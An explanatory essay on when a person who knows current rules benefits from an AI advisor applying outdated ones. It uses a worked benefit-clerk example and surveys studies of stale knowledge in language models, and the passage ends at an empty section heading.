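# Working with an outdated AI advisor: when a person who knows the current rules still benefits

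## A fast advisor with old rules and a slower person with the new ones

Many decisions in offices and clinics follow written rules. An AI system can apply these rules quickly, and it often serves as an *advisor* that recommends a decision while a person makes the final one. When the rules change, often on a fixed date, the advisor keeps applying the old ones until somebody updates it. That can take weeks or months, during which the person may already know the new rules.

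The AI's speed could make it worth keeping despite its outdated rules, because the person may have more cases than they have time to handle. Whether the pair can do better than both the person alone and the AI alone depends on how often the old and new rules disagree, what the person does with the recommendations, and, more than one might expect, what counts as doing better. Researchers have studied each of these factors, but no experiment seems to have combined all three, so the evidence comes from separate studies.

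A *policy* is a rule, written or learned from data, for deciding a case from its facts. An *outdated policy* fits earlier rules but not the current ones. Rules can change in several ways, the simplest being a moved threshold. After a modest change, the old and current rules still give the same decision in most cases. The *changed cases* are those where the decisions differ. An advisor's *reliability* is the share of cases in which its recommendation is correct under the current rule.

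### Reading the facts and applying the rule

Deciding a case means establishing the facts, for instance that a household had an income of 21,500 last year, and then applying the rule to them. An advisor with an outdated policy can get the facts right and still apply the wrong rule. A bare recommendation, or *verdict*, doesn't show which step went wrong, so a refusal looks the same whether the system misread a payslip or compared a correctly read income with last year's limit. To correct a misread payslip, the person has to go back to the documents. If only the limit is out of date, she just has to compare the income the system read with the current limit, provided she can see that income.

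Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025), in *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, make a similar distinction. In their model, two members of a team can disagree because they had different information or because they processed the same information differently. One reason they give for differences in processing is that AI models may "only be updated from time to time", whereas people go on gathering experience. They tested each source of disagreement in a separate experiment. In one, people estimating property prices had a photograph that the model lacked; in the other, people worked with image classifiers whose strengths differed from their own. In both experiments, the teams did better than either member alone. Neither experiment involved a changed rule, and this difference matters because a person who knows the new rule has an unusually simple advantage, a correction she can write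 down in one line.

This problem could plausibly arise in benefit offices. *Due Process on Hold* (2026), a study of access to the US food-assistance programme SNAP, cites a randomised trial in which chatbots helped caseworkers answer factual questions when the chatbots were accurate. An outdated advisor is accurate about incomes but not about eligibility.

### A clerk, 480 minutes and 100 applications

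For example, a clerk in such an office might have 100 applications to decide in a working day of 480 minutes. Each takes her 12 minutes, so alone she decides 40 and leaves 60 undecided. An AI advisor reads the income on every application correctly, in seconds. Its policy grants the benefit to anyone with an income of up to 20,000. Sixty of the applicants qualify under that limit, so the advisor recommends 60 grants and 40 refusals.

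The limit is now 24,000. Ten of the 40 applicants whom the advisor would refuse have incomes between the old and new limits, so they qualify under the current rule. The advisor gets these ten changed cases wrong and the other 90 cases right, so its reliability is 90 percent.

The clerk signs every decision. She can accept a verdict or work through the application herself. *Overreliance* means accepting a verdict when it is wrong, which here would mean refusing someone who earns 22,000. The example is simpler than real cases because eligibility depends only on income and the clerk makes no mistakes on the applications she finishes.

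### Three ways to score the team

*Complementarity* is the usual name for a team that does better than the person alone and better than the AI alone. To make this exact, researchers choose a loss, a number that grows with the errors made, such as the share of cases decided wrongly. Write $L_H$ for the person's average loss, $L_{AI}$ for the AI's and $L_T$ for the team's. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, give the standard definition, which is that the team achieves complementarity when

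$$L_T < \min(L_H, L_{AI}).$$

The difference between the right side and the left is the size of the gain.

Hemmer and colleagues use 25 invented cases to illustrate how much room a team can have to improve on the AI. The AI errs on 13 cases and the person on 15, but both err on only five. A team that always picked whichever answer was right would make five errors, eight fewer than the AI. They then imagine a more ordinary team that makes nine errors, which removes four of the AI's 13 errors, all of which it could in principle have removed.

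Choosing between the two answers doesn't help in the last five cases, because both are wrong. Ferrario (2026), in *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, turns this into a stricter standard, which compares the team with the better member on each case instead of the better member overall. He proves that a team that only selects one of its members' answers can never beat that standard. The clerk's team is of this kind because a yes-or-no decision has no third answer, so it can gain only by choosing well between her answer and the advisor's.

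Now let the clerk use the advisor in the plainest way. She takes applications in the order in which they arrived, works out as many as she has time for, and accepts the advisor's verdict on the rest. In a full day she reworks 40. On average four of the ten changed cases are among them, and she corrects those four; the other six go out as wrongful refusals. The office ends the day with 94 correct decisions. (She could do better by choosing which 40 to rework, since even a wrong verdict carries information.)

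Whether this is complementarity depends on the measure. On accuracy it isn't, because the team decides 6 percent of its cases wrongly, while the clerk alone makes no errors, which no team could improve on. But working alone, she leaves 60 people without an answer. On *cases completed*, meaning correct decisions by the end of the day, it is complementarity, because the team completes 94, compared with 40 for the clerk alone and 90 for the advisor alone.

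The sensible way to compare time is to measure how long it takes to reach a stated standard. A team with a person in it will always use more of that person's time than an AI running alone, so a simple count of minutes could never favour the team. Suppose the office requires 92 correct decisions out of 100. The clerk alone would need 1,104 minutes, and the advisor alone would never reach the standard. Together they need about 240 minutes, because reworking 20 applications turns up two changed cases on average. If the office requires all 100 to be correct, the advantage disappears, because a clerk who works in order of arrival has to open every file to be sure she has caught every changed case.

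| Measure | Clerk alone | AI alone | Team, in order of arrival | Complementarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions, as a share of cases decided | 0% | 10% | 6% | No |
| Correct decisions within 480 minutes | 40 | 90 | 94 | Yes |
| Clerk's minutes until 92 decisions are correct | 1,104 | never | 240 | Yes |
| Clerk's minutes until all 100 are correct | 1,200 | never | 1,200 | No |

The same two members, working in the same way, thus fail on two rows and succeed on two. The result depends heavily on whether an undecided application counts as an error. If it does, the clerk alone has a loss of 60 percent, and the team wins on accuracy too.

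The standard definition leaves all of this out, and Ferrario and colleagues object to it on roughly these grounds. It compares only relative accuracy, so a tiny gain that takes hours of checking counts the same as a large one that takes little effort. They want researchers to look for "efficient complementarity" and to report how much time and effort a gain takes. They also warn that an average over all cases can hide a failure on one group of people. In the clerk's day, 94 out of 100 cases come out right, but all six errors fall on applicants with incomes between 20,000 and 24,000, the people the higher limit was meant to help.

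### What experiments have found on average

The largest body of evidence concerns accuracy and similar measures of quality. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) collected 370 comparisons from 106 experiments, reported in 74 papers that appeared between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. The paper puts the results on a common scale, Hedges' $g$, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations.

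The combinations did worse than the better of their two members alone ($g = -0.23$, 95 percent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). They did better than the person alone ($g = 0.64$, 0.53 to 0.74), although there were signs that journals favour positive results for this comparison. So an advisor usually helped people, but an employer who cared only about the measured outcome would, on average, have done better to use only the stronger member.

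That average combines two different groups. The team beat both the person and the AI when the person was the better of the two ($g = 0.46$), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better ($g = -0.54$). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the split with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, who used the same interface for several tasks and an AI that was right 73 percent of the time in each. People spotting fake hotel reviews scored 55 percent alone and 69 percent with the AI, still below the AI's own score. People identifying birds scored 81 percent alone and 90 percent with the AI. The proposed explanation, which the meta-analysis did not test, is that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust an advisor.

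On any single application, the clerk is more accurate than the advisor, at 100 percent against 90, which puts her in the same group as the people identifying birds. Over a day, however, she gets far fewer applications right, 40 against the advisor's 90. This ambiguity rarely arises in the experiments. Vaccaro and colleagues left out tasks that one member cannot do alone. They note that many experiments report only a single measure of overall accuracy, and they ask future researchers to report completion time and cost as well. Their result therefore applies to the first row of the table and is little evidence about the others.

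These experiments also differ from the clerk's office in that most participants had little chance of working out where the AI went wrong. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the same 74 papers and found that only ten included conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after each case. The typical study had a single session with 30 trials and no practice. In the studies with feedback, teams did somewhat better relative to their stronger member, with a difference in $g$ of 0.34, but the interval runs from −0.01 to 0.69 and no study had varied feedback deliberately. The finding is suggestive at most, but if it holds, it favours the clerk, who knows the advisor's weak spot from the notice that announced the new limit and doesn't have to find it by trial and error.

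In over 95 percent of the systems in the meta-analysis, the person made the final decision, as the clerk does. Only three experiments assigned the person and the AI separate parts of the task in advance. Their average gain was $g = 0.22$, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87, which is too wide to show whether dividing the task helps. More evidence would be useful because this division seems well suited to an outdated advisor, with the AI reading the incomes and the person applying the limit.

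### How much error the two may share

Averages don't show the conditions under which a given team succeeds. Several papers from 2026 state those conditions exactly, and all of them depend on how the person's errors relate to the advisor's.

Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, consider a person who estimates a number, $\theta$, and is unsure how good her advisor is. Her own estimate is $\phi_H$ and the advisor's is $\phi_{AI}$. Let $\delta$ be the smallest covariance between the advisor's estimate and the truth that she considers possible, and $\gamma$ the largest covariance between the advisor's errors and her own. She may adjust her estimate by adding the advisor's, multiplied by some fixed positive weight. There is a weight that is sure to lower her expected squared error, whatever the advisor's true quality within the range she allows, if and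 only if

$$\gamma < \delta \, \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\phi_H \mid \theta)}{\mathrm{Var}(\phi_H)}.$$

The fraction is how much of the variation in her estimates is noise. If a fifth of it is noise, the shared error must stay below a fifth of $\delta$. The less noisy her estimates are, the less shared error she can tolerate, and as her noise approaches zero the advisor has nothing left to correct. This limit depends largely on her not knowing exactly how the advisor's estimates relate to the truth and to her own. If she knew, she could benefit from any information in them that she did not already have.

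The bound compares the team only with the person working alone, so meeting it does not guarantee that the team also beats the AI. The model also assumes that errors average out to zero, but errors from an outdated rule do not.

To see the effect of the second limit, suppose every estimate from the advisor is 4,000 too low. A constant offset has no covariance with anything, so $\delta$ and $\gamma$ don't change. A person who knows about the offset can add 4,000 back, and the bound applies unchanged. If she doesn't know about it and gives the advisor a weight of $b$, the offset adds $b^2 \times 4{,}000^2$ to her expected squared error. This goes beyond what Byun and Wilder prove, but it follows from the same algebra. A systematic error therefore does little harm if she knows its size and direction, while a shared error does a great deal of harm because nothing in her own judgement can reveal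 it.

People and AI models also often make the same errors. Byun and Wilder compared forecasts by people and by GPT-5 models on two collections of questions. On ForecastBench, a set of forecasting questions about data series and prediction markets, human and model errors had a correlation of 0.96, and combining the forecasts was no more accurate than the best use of the human forecasts alone. When the task was to predict the results of 43 social science experiments, the correlation was 0.22 and combining the forecasts improved accuracy slightly. Instructions meant to make the model think differently from people made the correlation negative in one of 12 attempts.

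*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) gives a condition for yes-or-no decisions like the clerk's that can be checked by counting. It assumes that the team never departs from an answer on which both members agree, so only disagreements matter. An override is a final decision that follows the person against the AI, and a concession is one that follows the AI against the person. The team beats both members if and only if correct overrides outnumber wrong ones and correct concessions outnumber wrong ones.

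The clerk's day fits the condition if an unfinished application counts as a wrong answer on her part. Her four corrections are good overrides and she makes no bad ones, which raises the team's score from the advisor's 90 to 94. The 54 correct verdicts she accepts on unopened files are good concessions, which raise the score from her own 40 to the same 94. If she had deferred to the advisor on the four changed cases, the team would have scored 90, no better than the advisor alone. The condition also explains the "no" in the first row of the table, because she is never wrong on the applications she finishes and so has no good concession to make there.

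Campagner and colleagues checked their condition against seven clinical studies in which doctors gave a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then made a final decision. In three studies, the doctors and AI together did better than either alone. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than the doctors, who overrode it wrongly more often than rightly. For knee scans, there were 238 wrong overrides and 202 right ones. Campagner and colleagues describe a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it, but their numbers fit at least as well with doctors being too reluctant to accept its corrections. The radiologists reading the knee scans gave in to a wrong AI answer 21 times, and they kept a wrong answer of their own against a correct AI more than ten times as often. Giving a diagnosis before seeing the advice may have made them stubborn, and they had no notice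 telling them where the AI was likely to fail. The clerk has such a notice, so she can accept the advisor's verdicts on cases it doesn't cover.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) reaches a compatible result by splitting the benefit of an advisor into two terms. For squared error and related losses, the improvement over the person alone equals the value of the information the advisor adds to hers, minus the harm from her using it badly. The value of the added information shrinks as overlap, the share of the advisor's information that she already has, grows. Overlap also adds to the harm, because people tend to mistake agreement for independent confirmation even when both have seen the same evidence. With a lot of overlap, a person who makes this mistake is better off without the advisor.

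The overlap between what the clerk and her advisor know varies from file to file. The advisor's reading of the income adds nothing if she reads the application in full, but it is all new to her if she never has time to open it. In the model, if AI improves but people's use of it does not, the AI eventually does better alone. Better reading cannot do that for the clerk's advisor, which already reads every income correctly and stays at 90 because its limit is outdated.

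Other measurements suggest that people are at least better placed than a second AI to catch a model's errors. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), committees of three human raters were about as accurate as an AI model (62.5 percent against 65.3), but human and model errors correlated at 0.41, compared with 0.60 for two different models. If the right answer had been chosen whenever either party had it, a person and a model would have scored 78 to 79 percent, and the two models 75 percent. Similarly, the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that, across over 40,000 diagnoses, groups of doctors and AI systems did best because the two make systematically different errors, which cancel out. An earlier paper, *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), found smaller gains from AI assistance on the one task where the AI's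 errors were more like people's.

None of these studies involved an outdated rule, where the person's errors might overlap even less with the advisor's. A clerk who remembers the new limit makes none of the advisor's ten errors. A clerk who applied the old limit of 20,000 for years and slips back into it late in the afternoon makes some of them, and on those applications the advisor's verdict will seem to confirm hers.

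## What it means for an AI's rules to be outdated

All ten of the advisor's errors in the clerk's office are refusals of people with incomes between 20,000 and 24,000. Another faulty advisor might also get ten applications in 100 wrong, but its errors could be among any of the applications. An outdated policy gives wrong verdicts where the rules have changed, and those verdicts would have been right before the change.

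To put this exactly, write $r_t(x)$ for the correct decision at time $t$ on a case with facts $x$. A policy is outdated at time $t$ if it gives the decisions of an earlier rule, $r_s$, and at least one case is a changed case. The set of changed cases is

$$C = \{x : r_s(x) \neq r_t(x)\}.$$

An advisor that follows the outdated rule $r_s$ perfectly is wrong on every case in $C$ and right on all the others, so its errors are systematic. Anyone who knows both rules can work out $C$ without seeing any of the advisor's verdicts. If the only change is a moved limit, $C$ can be described in one sentence.

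*Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same definition for facts, such as who coaches a football team. A fact has drifted if the correct answer at a model's *training cutoff*, the date at which its training text ends, differs from the correct answer now. Drift depends only on changes in the world, so a fact can drift even if the model never learned the old answer. Suppose a team had coach A until 2020, B until 2023 and C since then. For a model with a 2022 cutoff, this fact has drifted by 2026, whether the model names B, who was the right answer at its cutoff, or D, who never coached the team.

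The date matters just as much for documents. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) took 48 internet standards that had since been replaced and wrote an answer citing each one. Each answer is correct only if the question is about a date before the standard was replaced. They also included older standards that a newer document had updated but not replaced. These remain in force, so a new notice on the same subject doesn't by itself make a rule outdated.

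Changing only the date also helps distinguish an outdated rule from other sources of error. A random slip would have been just as wrong last year, and the advisor might not repeat it on a similar application. If an applicant left a second job off the form, the advisor may apply the right rule to incomplete facts, and can correct the error only with the missing payslip.

A rule that was never right is harder to distinguish from an outdated one. Suppose someone typed 2,000 instead of 20,000 when setting up the system. The resulting errors are systematic and easy to describe, but they would not have been correct at any earlier date. No official notice mentions the mistake, so somebody has to discover it from the verdicts. Identifying which kind of error caused a wrong refusal requires either a run of cases or a look at the rule itself.

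### Five kinds of change

Rules change in different ways, and the changed cases lie in different places. The table starts each time from the old limit of 20,000.

| Change | New rule | Changed cases |
|---|---|---|
| Limit loosened | The limit rises to 24,000 | Incomes above 20,000 and up to 24,000 |
| Limit tightened | The limit falls to 18,000 | Incomes above 18,000 and up to 20,000 |
| Factor added | Savings must also be below 10,000 | Incomes up to 20,000 with savings of 10,000 or more |
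| Exception added | Carers qualify at any income | Carers with incomes above 20,000 |
| Whole rule replaced | Households qualify if rent takes over a third of their income | Every household on which the two tests disagree |

When a new rule adds a factor such as savings, the advisor may never have read that information because the old rule didn't use it. The clerk then can't correct the verdict from what the advisor has read, a problem that doesn't arise when only a limit has moved. When a new rule replaces the old one entirely, the cases whose verdicts change may have nothing obvious in common, and finding them can mean applying both rules to every file.

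*Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) collects real examples from German law to test AI models. One change loosened a requirement. Until the end of 2024, tenants who objected to the termination of a lease had to do so in a signed letter, but since then an email has been enough. Another change added an exception that has allowed the police since August 2017 to order a blood sample for certain traffic offences without asking a judge. A third raised the cap on what auditors owe for negligence from 1 million to 1.5 million euros for some companies, which loosened the limit on what clients can recover but increased what auditors may have to pay.

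*Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) gives an example of a whole rule being replaced. In 2024, the US Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*, the doctrine that had for four decades required courts to defer to federal agencies.

Many amendments change no decision. Prior and colleagues had an AI model write questions that the old and new versions of a law should answer differently. Legal experts accepted only 312 of the 697 questions. They often rejected a question because the amendment was merely editorial or because both versions gave the same result.

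### Concept drift and a change in who applies

In machine learning, *concept drift* is a change in the link between the facts of a case and the correct decision. Formally, it is a change over time in $P_t(y \mid x)$, the probability at time $t$ that $y$ is the correct decision given the facts $x$. A written rule gives one correct decision for each set of facts, so concept drift under a written rule amounts to a change in the rule.

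The mix of cases, $P_t(x)$, can also change while the rule stays the same. If a local factory moves its staff to shorter hours, more people with incomes just above 20,000 may apply. While the old limit is in force this does the advisor no harm, because it refuses all of them correctly. (A model that has learned its policy from examples might do worse, if it saw few such people in training.)

Once the limit has risen, the two kinds of change interact. The reliability of an advisor that follows the old rule perfectly is

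$$1 - P_t(C),$$

where $P_t(C)$ is the share of arriving cases that are changed cases. In the clerk's office that share is 10 percent. If the shorter hours at the factory double it, reliability falls from 90 to 80 percent, although nobody has touched the rule or the advisor. So reliability isn't a fixed property of an outdated system, and a fall in it doesn't show that the rules have changed again.

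### How language models come to hold old rules

Conventional benefits software stores a limit as a number that someone can find and replace. A language model has no such entry because it learns the limit from very large collections of text, including guides, news stories and forum posts that mention the old one. Training on that text can't teach it a rule adopted after the text was collected.

A model's cutoff is also less clear than the single date its company publishes. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) asked a range of models 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025, scored the answers from 0 to 2, and looked for dates at which the average dropped. xAI's Grok-4 scored well until late 2024, which is consistent with its declared cutoff of November 2024. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 has a declared cutoff of January 2025, but its scores dropped twice, averaging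 1.25 until February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B had a declared cutoff of July 2024, but its scores fell in September 2023, and the model gave September 2021 when asked for its cutoff.

Pęzik and colleagues suggest that several partial cutoffs in one model reflect separate phases of training. But in their results, 11 models from nine companies have a drop dated 19 or 26 February 2023, and nine companies are unlikely to have ended a phase of training in the same week or so. A common cause seems more plausible, either in the questions or in the web text used to train all these models. If the cause is the web text, a model may have learned little about rules adopted well before its official cutoff.

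Old rules also appear in more of a model's training text than new ones. van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, counted how often each year appears after the word "In" in the training data of OLMo 2, a model whose data are public. The data run to 2023, but the most frequent years were 2008 in the first stage of training and 2010 in the second. Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025), in *Facts Fade Fast*, likewise found that the oldest reviews of medical evidence had the most mentions in OLMo's training text, probably because they had had the longest time to spread. By the same logic, a benefit limit that stood for 15 years and changed last year would have 15 years of web pages describing it, while the new limit would have only one.

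A model that is told today's date can state it correctly and still write as if it were an earlier year. When van Adrichem and colleagues put a year in the prompt, models named that year as the current one 94.6 percent of the time. But their verb tense, such as whether they continued "In 2024 there" with "was" or "will", shifted to match only 1.7 percent of the time.

### Tests in medicine

Several groups have measured how often models give outdated answers from memory. Vladika and colleagues used reviews from the Cochrane Collaboration, which summarises medical trials and revises its conclusions as new evidence appears. They used an AI model to turn each review's aim into a question and its conclusion into one of three labels: supported, refuted or not enough information. The full set, MedRevQA, has 16,501 question-answer pairs. A smaller set, MedChangeQA, has the 512 questions on which a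 later review reached a different conclusion. In 2011, for example, reviewers couldn't say whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children, but by 2019 they had concluded that the drugs may help.

On the changed questions, the eight models gave the outdated label in 32.0 to 40.6 percent of their answers. Random guessing among the three labels would produce the outdated one 33 percent of the time, so these rates are weaker evidence of consistent reliance on outdated knowledge than Vladika and colleagues suggest. Six models matched the old labels slightly better than the new ones, but Llama 3.3 and OLMo 2 did the opposite. In addition, 237 of the 512 old labels were "not enough information", so nearly half of the changed questions had no definite answer before.

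Across the full set, average scores were lower for every year after 2016 than for any year before it, although the models' training text ran to 2023. The cutoff can't explain a decline that starts so early, but a shortage of text about newer reviews could.

*Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) introduces TempoMed-Bench, a test that separates outdated answers from other errors. Its 721 questions are about differences between successive guidelines by the same medical society. Each question offers the current recommendation, the outdated one, two plausible but wrong alternatives, and "I don't know".

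GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 70.7 percent of the time, the outdated one 15.1 percent, and either of two other wrong treatments 2.9 percent. The outdated treatment therefore made up 84 percent of its wrong choices, compared with the 33 percent expected from choosing at random among the three wrong treatments. For the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, the figure is 64 percent. The stronger model makes fewer errors, but a larger share of them are answers that used to be right. This is the best evidence here that the errors of capable models follow old rules, although an AI model wrote the two other wrong treatments and they may have been easy to dismiss.

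TempoMed-Bench also showed that models did gradually worse on newer guidelines, with no sudden drop at the cutoff. Ahmed and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tested 12 models on medical recommendations that official bodies had reversed. Nearly all the models' answers were right when the reversal was years older than the training data. On recent reversals, accuracy fell to 76 percent for GPT-4o and 87 percent for Claude Opus 4.5. The recent questions may also have been harder in other ways.

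Cancer guidelines change especially fast. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (Huang, Quan and colleagues, August 2026) introduced SEER-Bench, a set of 1,992 cases from US cancer records. The task is to stage each cancer, or work out how far it has advanced, under the current rules. Claude Opus 4.6 got 67.3 percent right, Gemini 3.1 Pro 65.6 percent and GPT-5.4 65.1 percent. These scores alone don't show how many of the errors come from old rules, since staging a cancer is difficult under any rules.

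In the same paper, Huang and colleagues had experts check the answers in an older test, MedGUIDE, against current guidelines. The experts found that 92.2 percent of the liver-cancer answers still held, but only 43.8 percent of the answers on the most common type of lung cancer did. A model that always gave the current recommendation would therefore match the old lung-cancer answers on about 44 percent of the questions. GPT-5.4 matched them on 82.1 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 85.1 percent, so at least 38 percent of GPT-5.4's answers and 41 percent of Gemini's were recommendations that no longer hold. For Claude Opus 4.6, which matched 50.6 percent, the same calculation gives a minimum of only 7 percent, so models of similar strength can differ a great deal. Some questions may not have offered the current recommendation as an option, which would make the models look more outdated than they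 are.

The newest models in any of these tests date from spring 2026, and later ones probably score higher on the same questions. But better training can't teach a model a rule adopted after that training ended.

### Tests in law and software

Prior and colleagues wrote 115 questions about German laws that had changed after November 2024, which is later than the training data of the two models they tested. They chose each question so that the old version of the law leads to the wrong answer. Without access to the law, ChatGPT-5.1 reached the correct outcome on 40 percent of the questions and Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 24 percent. The model that graded the answers gave neither model full marks for legal reasoning on any question.

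An advisor that followed the old law exactly would have got all of these outcomes wrong, while one that guessed would have got about half of the yes-or-no questions right. The models scored between the two. Prior and colleagues report that the models confidently applied the superseded provision in most cases, and they attribute much of the partial success to lucky guesses.

An AI's knowledge of software can also become outdated, because the functions that programmers call change from one release of a library to the next. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026) cites earlier measurements across eight libraries, which found that in 25 to 38 percent of cases models used functions that the libraries' makers were phasing out. *LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 29 versions of three widely used Python libraries, with about 125,000 test items. GPT-5.4 scored 92.0 on functions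 that had stayed the same and 86.4 on functions that had changed. The largest Qwen3.5 model scored 80.2 and 68.9, respectively.

Naming the required version in the prompt made no difference to accuracy, and giving models more time to reason raised scores without closing the gap. A description of the function helped by 10 to 20 points, so the models could use relevant information once they had it. (Supplying the new rule itself, by prompt or by search, has complications of its own.)

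### Whether anything warns the person

If models flagged answers that might be old, the clerk could check only those. Some models do decline questions about recent events. In LLMLagBench, Claude Sonnet 4 declined 95 percent of questions about events after its last drop in accuracy, but the small Gemma 3 4B declined only 13 percent. Those questions are easier to recognize as recent because they concern news tied to a date. A question about whether a household qualifies for a benefit contains no sign that the answer changed last spring.

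Pęzik and colleagues found an example in occupational health. They asked Llama 3.1 70B whether a blood lead level of 15 micrograms per decilitre in factory workers called for action. That level had been the European Union's legal limit since February 2024. The model based its advice on older, less protective US standards and gave no sign that they might be out of date.

In the German legal test, both models had instructions to give a fixed refusal if they lacked the information to answer. ChatGPT-5.1 never did so in 115 questions, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 did so 22 times. Models also differ in how often they answer "I don't know," for reasons that seem to have little to do with their knowledge. On TempoMed-Bench, GPT-4o chose that option 36.7 percent of the time and GPT-4.1 never did.

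Elbadry and colleagues tested whether less visible signals, measures of a model's confidence, could pick out facts that had changed since training. They asked six models, each with at most 9 billion parameters, 3,511 questions about who held posts or owned companies. A standard score for such measures is the probability that they rank a randomly chosen changed fact above a randomly chosen unchanged one, so random guessing would score 0.5. The confidence measures scored between 0.49 and 0.56, which makes them almost useless for detecting changed facts.

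A simple classifier trained on the models' internal activations, the numbers a network computes while producing an answer, scored between 0.80 and 0.93. When Elbadry and colleagues used it to choose a fifth of the answers for checking, it caught 63 percent of the outdated ones. The information is partly present inside the model but doesn't appear in the answer. This is promising for developers but doesn't help a clerk who sees only the text. The classifier has not yet been tested on larger models, or on rules instead of names.

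Huang and colleagues warn that overconfident rationales make outdated recommendations hard to detect. An argument from an old rule can be especially misleading because it is often sound apart from the rule itself. When they graded rationales, the strongest models nearly always gave correct reasons for their correct answers. That result doesn't show how convincing the reasons for wrong answers are, which only an experiment with readers could measure.

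### When old and new rules mix

So far the advisor has followed a single rule. But a language model trained on text from both periods might use the old limit for one application and the new limit for the next, which would weaken the claim that its errors are easy to describe.

How much it weakens the claim depends on what gets mixed. If the advisor picks one of the two limits at random for each application, its errors stay within the changed cases, because both limits give the same decision everywhere else. On average it gets five of the ten changed cases wrong instead of all ten, so its reliability rises to 95 percent. The clerk can still set aside every application with an income between 20,000 and 24,000. But she can no longer simply reverse the advisor's refusals in that range, since the advisor now grants some of these applications.

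An advisor that mixes parts of the old and new rules is worse. For example, the new rule might raise the income limit to 24,000 and also require savings below 10,000. A household with an income of 22,000 and savings of 12,000 doesn't qualify under either rule, previously because of its income and now because of its savings. An advisor that has picked up the new limit but not the savings test would grant the benefit. The clerk has no reason to look for this error, because the correct decision for this household hasn't changed.

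There is some evidence that models behave irregularly. Guan and colleagues took guidelines with one old and one new version and asked models whether they agreed with each version's recommendation as of each year from 2000 to 2026. Ideally, a model would switch from the old recommendation to the new one in the year of the update. GPT-5 did so in 3.6 percent of cases, and in 78.2 percent its answers followed no recognisable pattern. However, the percentages fit a sample of only 55 guideline changes, and a few stray answers among the 54 for each change could disrupt a pattern. MedGemma 4B's answers lacked a recognisable pattern in only 34.5 percent of cases, but mainly because it agreed with both recommendations for every year in over half the cases.

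This result gives the clerk reason for caution, but it doesn't directly measure her problem because she only asks about today's rule. A model that is inconsistent about 2009 may still be consistent about the present. A closer test would keep the date fixed and vary the applicant.

The software results support the same conclusion, and they do concern one version at a time. When Cipollone and colleagues asked models to list the inputs a function takes in a given version, 6 to 14 percent of the inputs they listed belonged to a different version. Depending on the model and library, another 7 to 42 percent matched no version, though some may work anyway. A programmer who checked only for inputs from other versions would miss many of these errors.

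## What a verdict under the old rule still tells the person

Suppose the outdated advisor refuses an applicant who earns 22,000. The refusal is wrong under the current limit, but the advisor refuses people only if they earn more than 20,000. A clerk who hasn't opened the file therefore still learns that the applicant's income is above 20,000.

The argument that she can use such a verdict has four steps:

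1. The verdict depends on the facts of the application.
2. The clerk knows the old rule, which the advisor still applies.
3. She can therefore work back from the verdict to the facts that could have produced it.
4. She applies the current rule to those facts. If they all lead to the same decision, she can decide without opening the file.

When the limit has risen from 20,000 to 24,000, a grant under the old limit means that the applicant's income is at most 20,000 and so also qualifies under the new one. The clerk can sign all 60 grants without reading the files. A refusal means only that the income is above 20,000, so she has to check whether it is also above 24,000. Ten of the 40 refused applicants now qualify. Reading those 40 files at 12 minutes each takes her whole 480-minute day, and all 100 decisions are correct, compared with 94 when she took files in order of arrival.

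### Which verdicts stay safe

A verdict is *safe* if it is correct under the current rule for every application that could have produced it. Grants are safe if everyone who qualified before still qualifies, and refusals are safe if everyone who didn't qualify before still doesn't. If the change made some people eligible and others ineligible, neither verdict is safe.

| Change to the old limit of 20,000 | Safe verdict | Files to open | Minutes |
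|---|---|---|---|
| Limit rises to 24,000 | Grant | 40 | 480 |
| Carers qualify at any income | Grant | 40 | 480 |
| Limit falls to 16,000 | Refusal | 60 | 720 |
| Savings must also be below 10,000 | Refusal | 60 | 720 |
| Limit rises to 24,000 and savings must be below 10,000 | Neither | 100 | 1,200 |
| Years lived in the district replace income | Neither | 100 | 1,200 |

The advisor gives the same 60 grants and 40 refusals in every row. Only the clerk's reading of them changes. (A safe grant settles only whether someone qualifies. If the new rules also changed the amount of the benefit, she would have to recalculate the payment.)

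The advisor's reliability is a poor guide to how useful its verdicts are. Suppose the limit falls to 16,000 and ten of the 60 people the advisor would accept earn more than that. The advisor is then 90 percent reliable, the same as after the rise to 24,000, but the clerk has to open 20 more files. Or suppose years of residence replace income as the test, the two are unrelated, and 70 of the 100 applicants qualify. The advisor will be right about 54 of them on average, but its verdicts won't help the clerk tell who qualifies. An advisor that was always wrong would be far more useful, because the clerk could reverse every verdict.

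### Where the argument can fail

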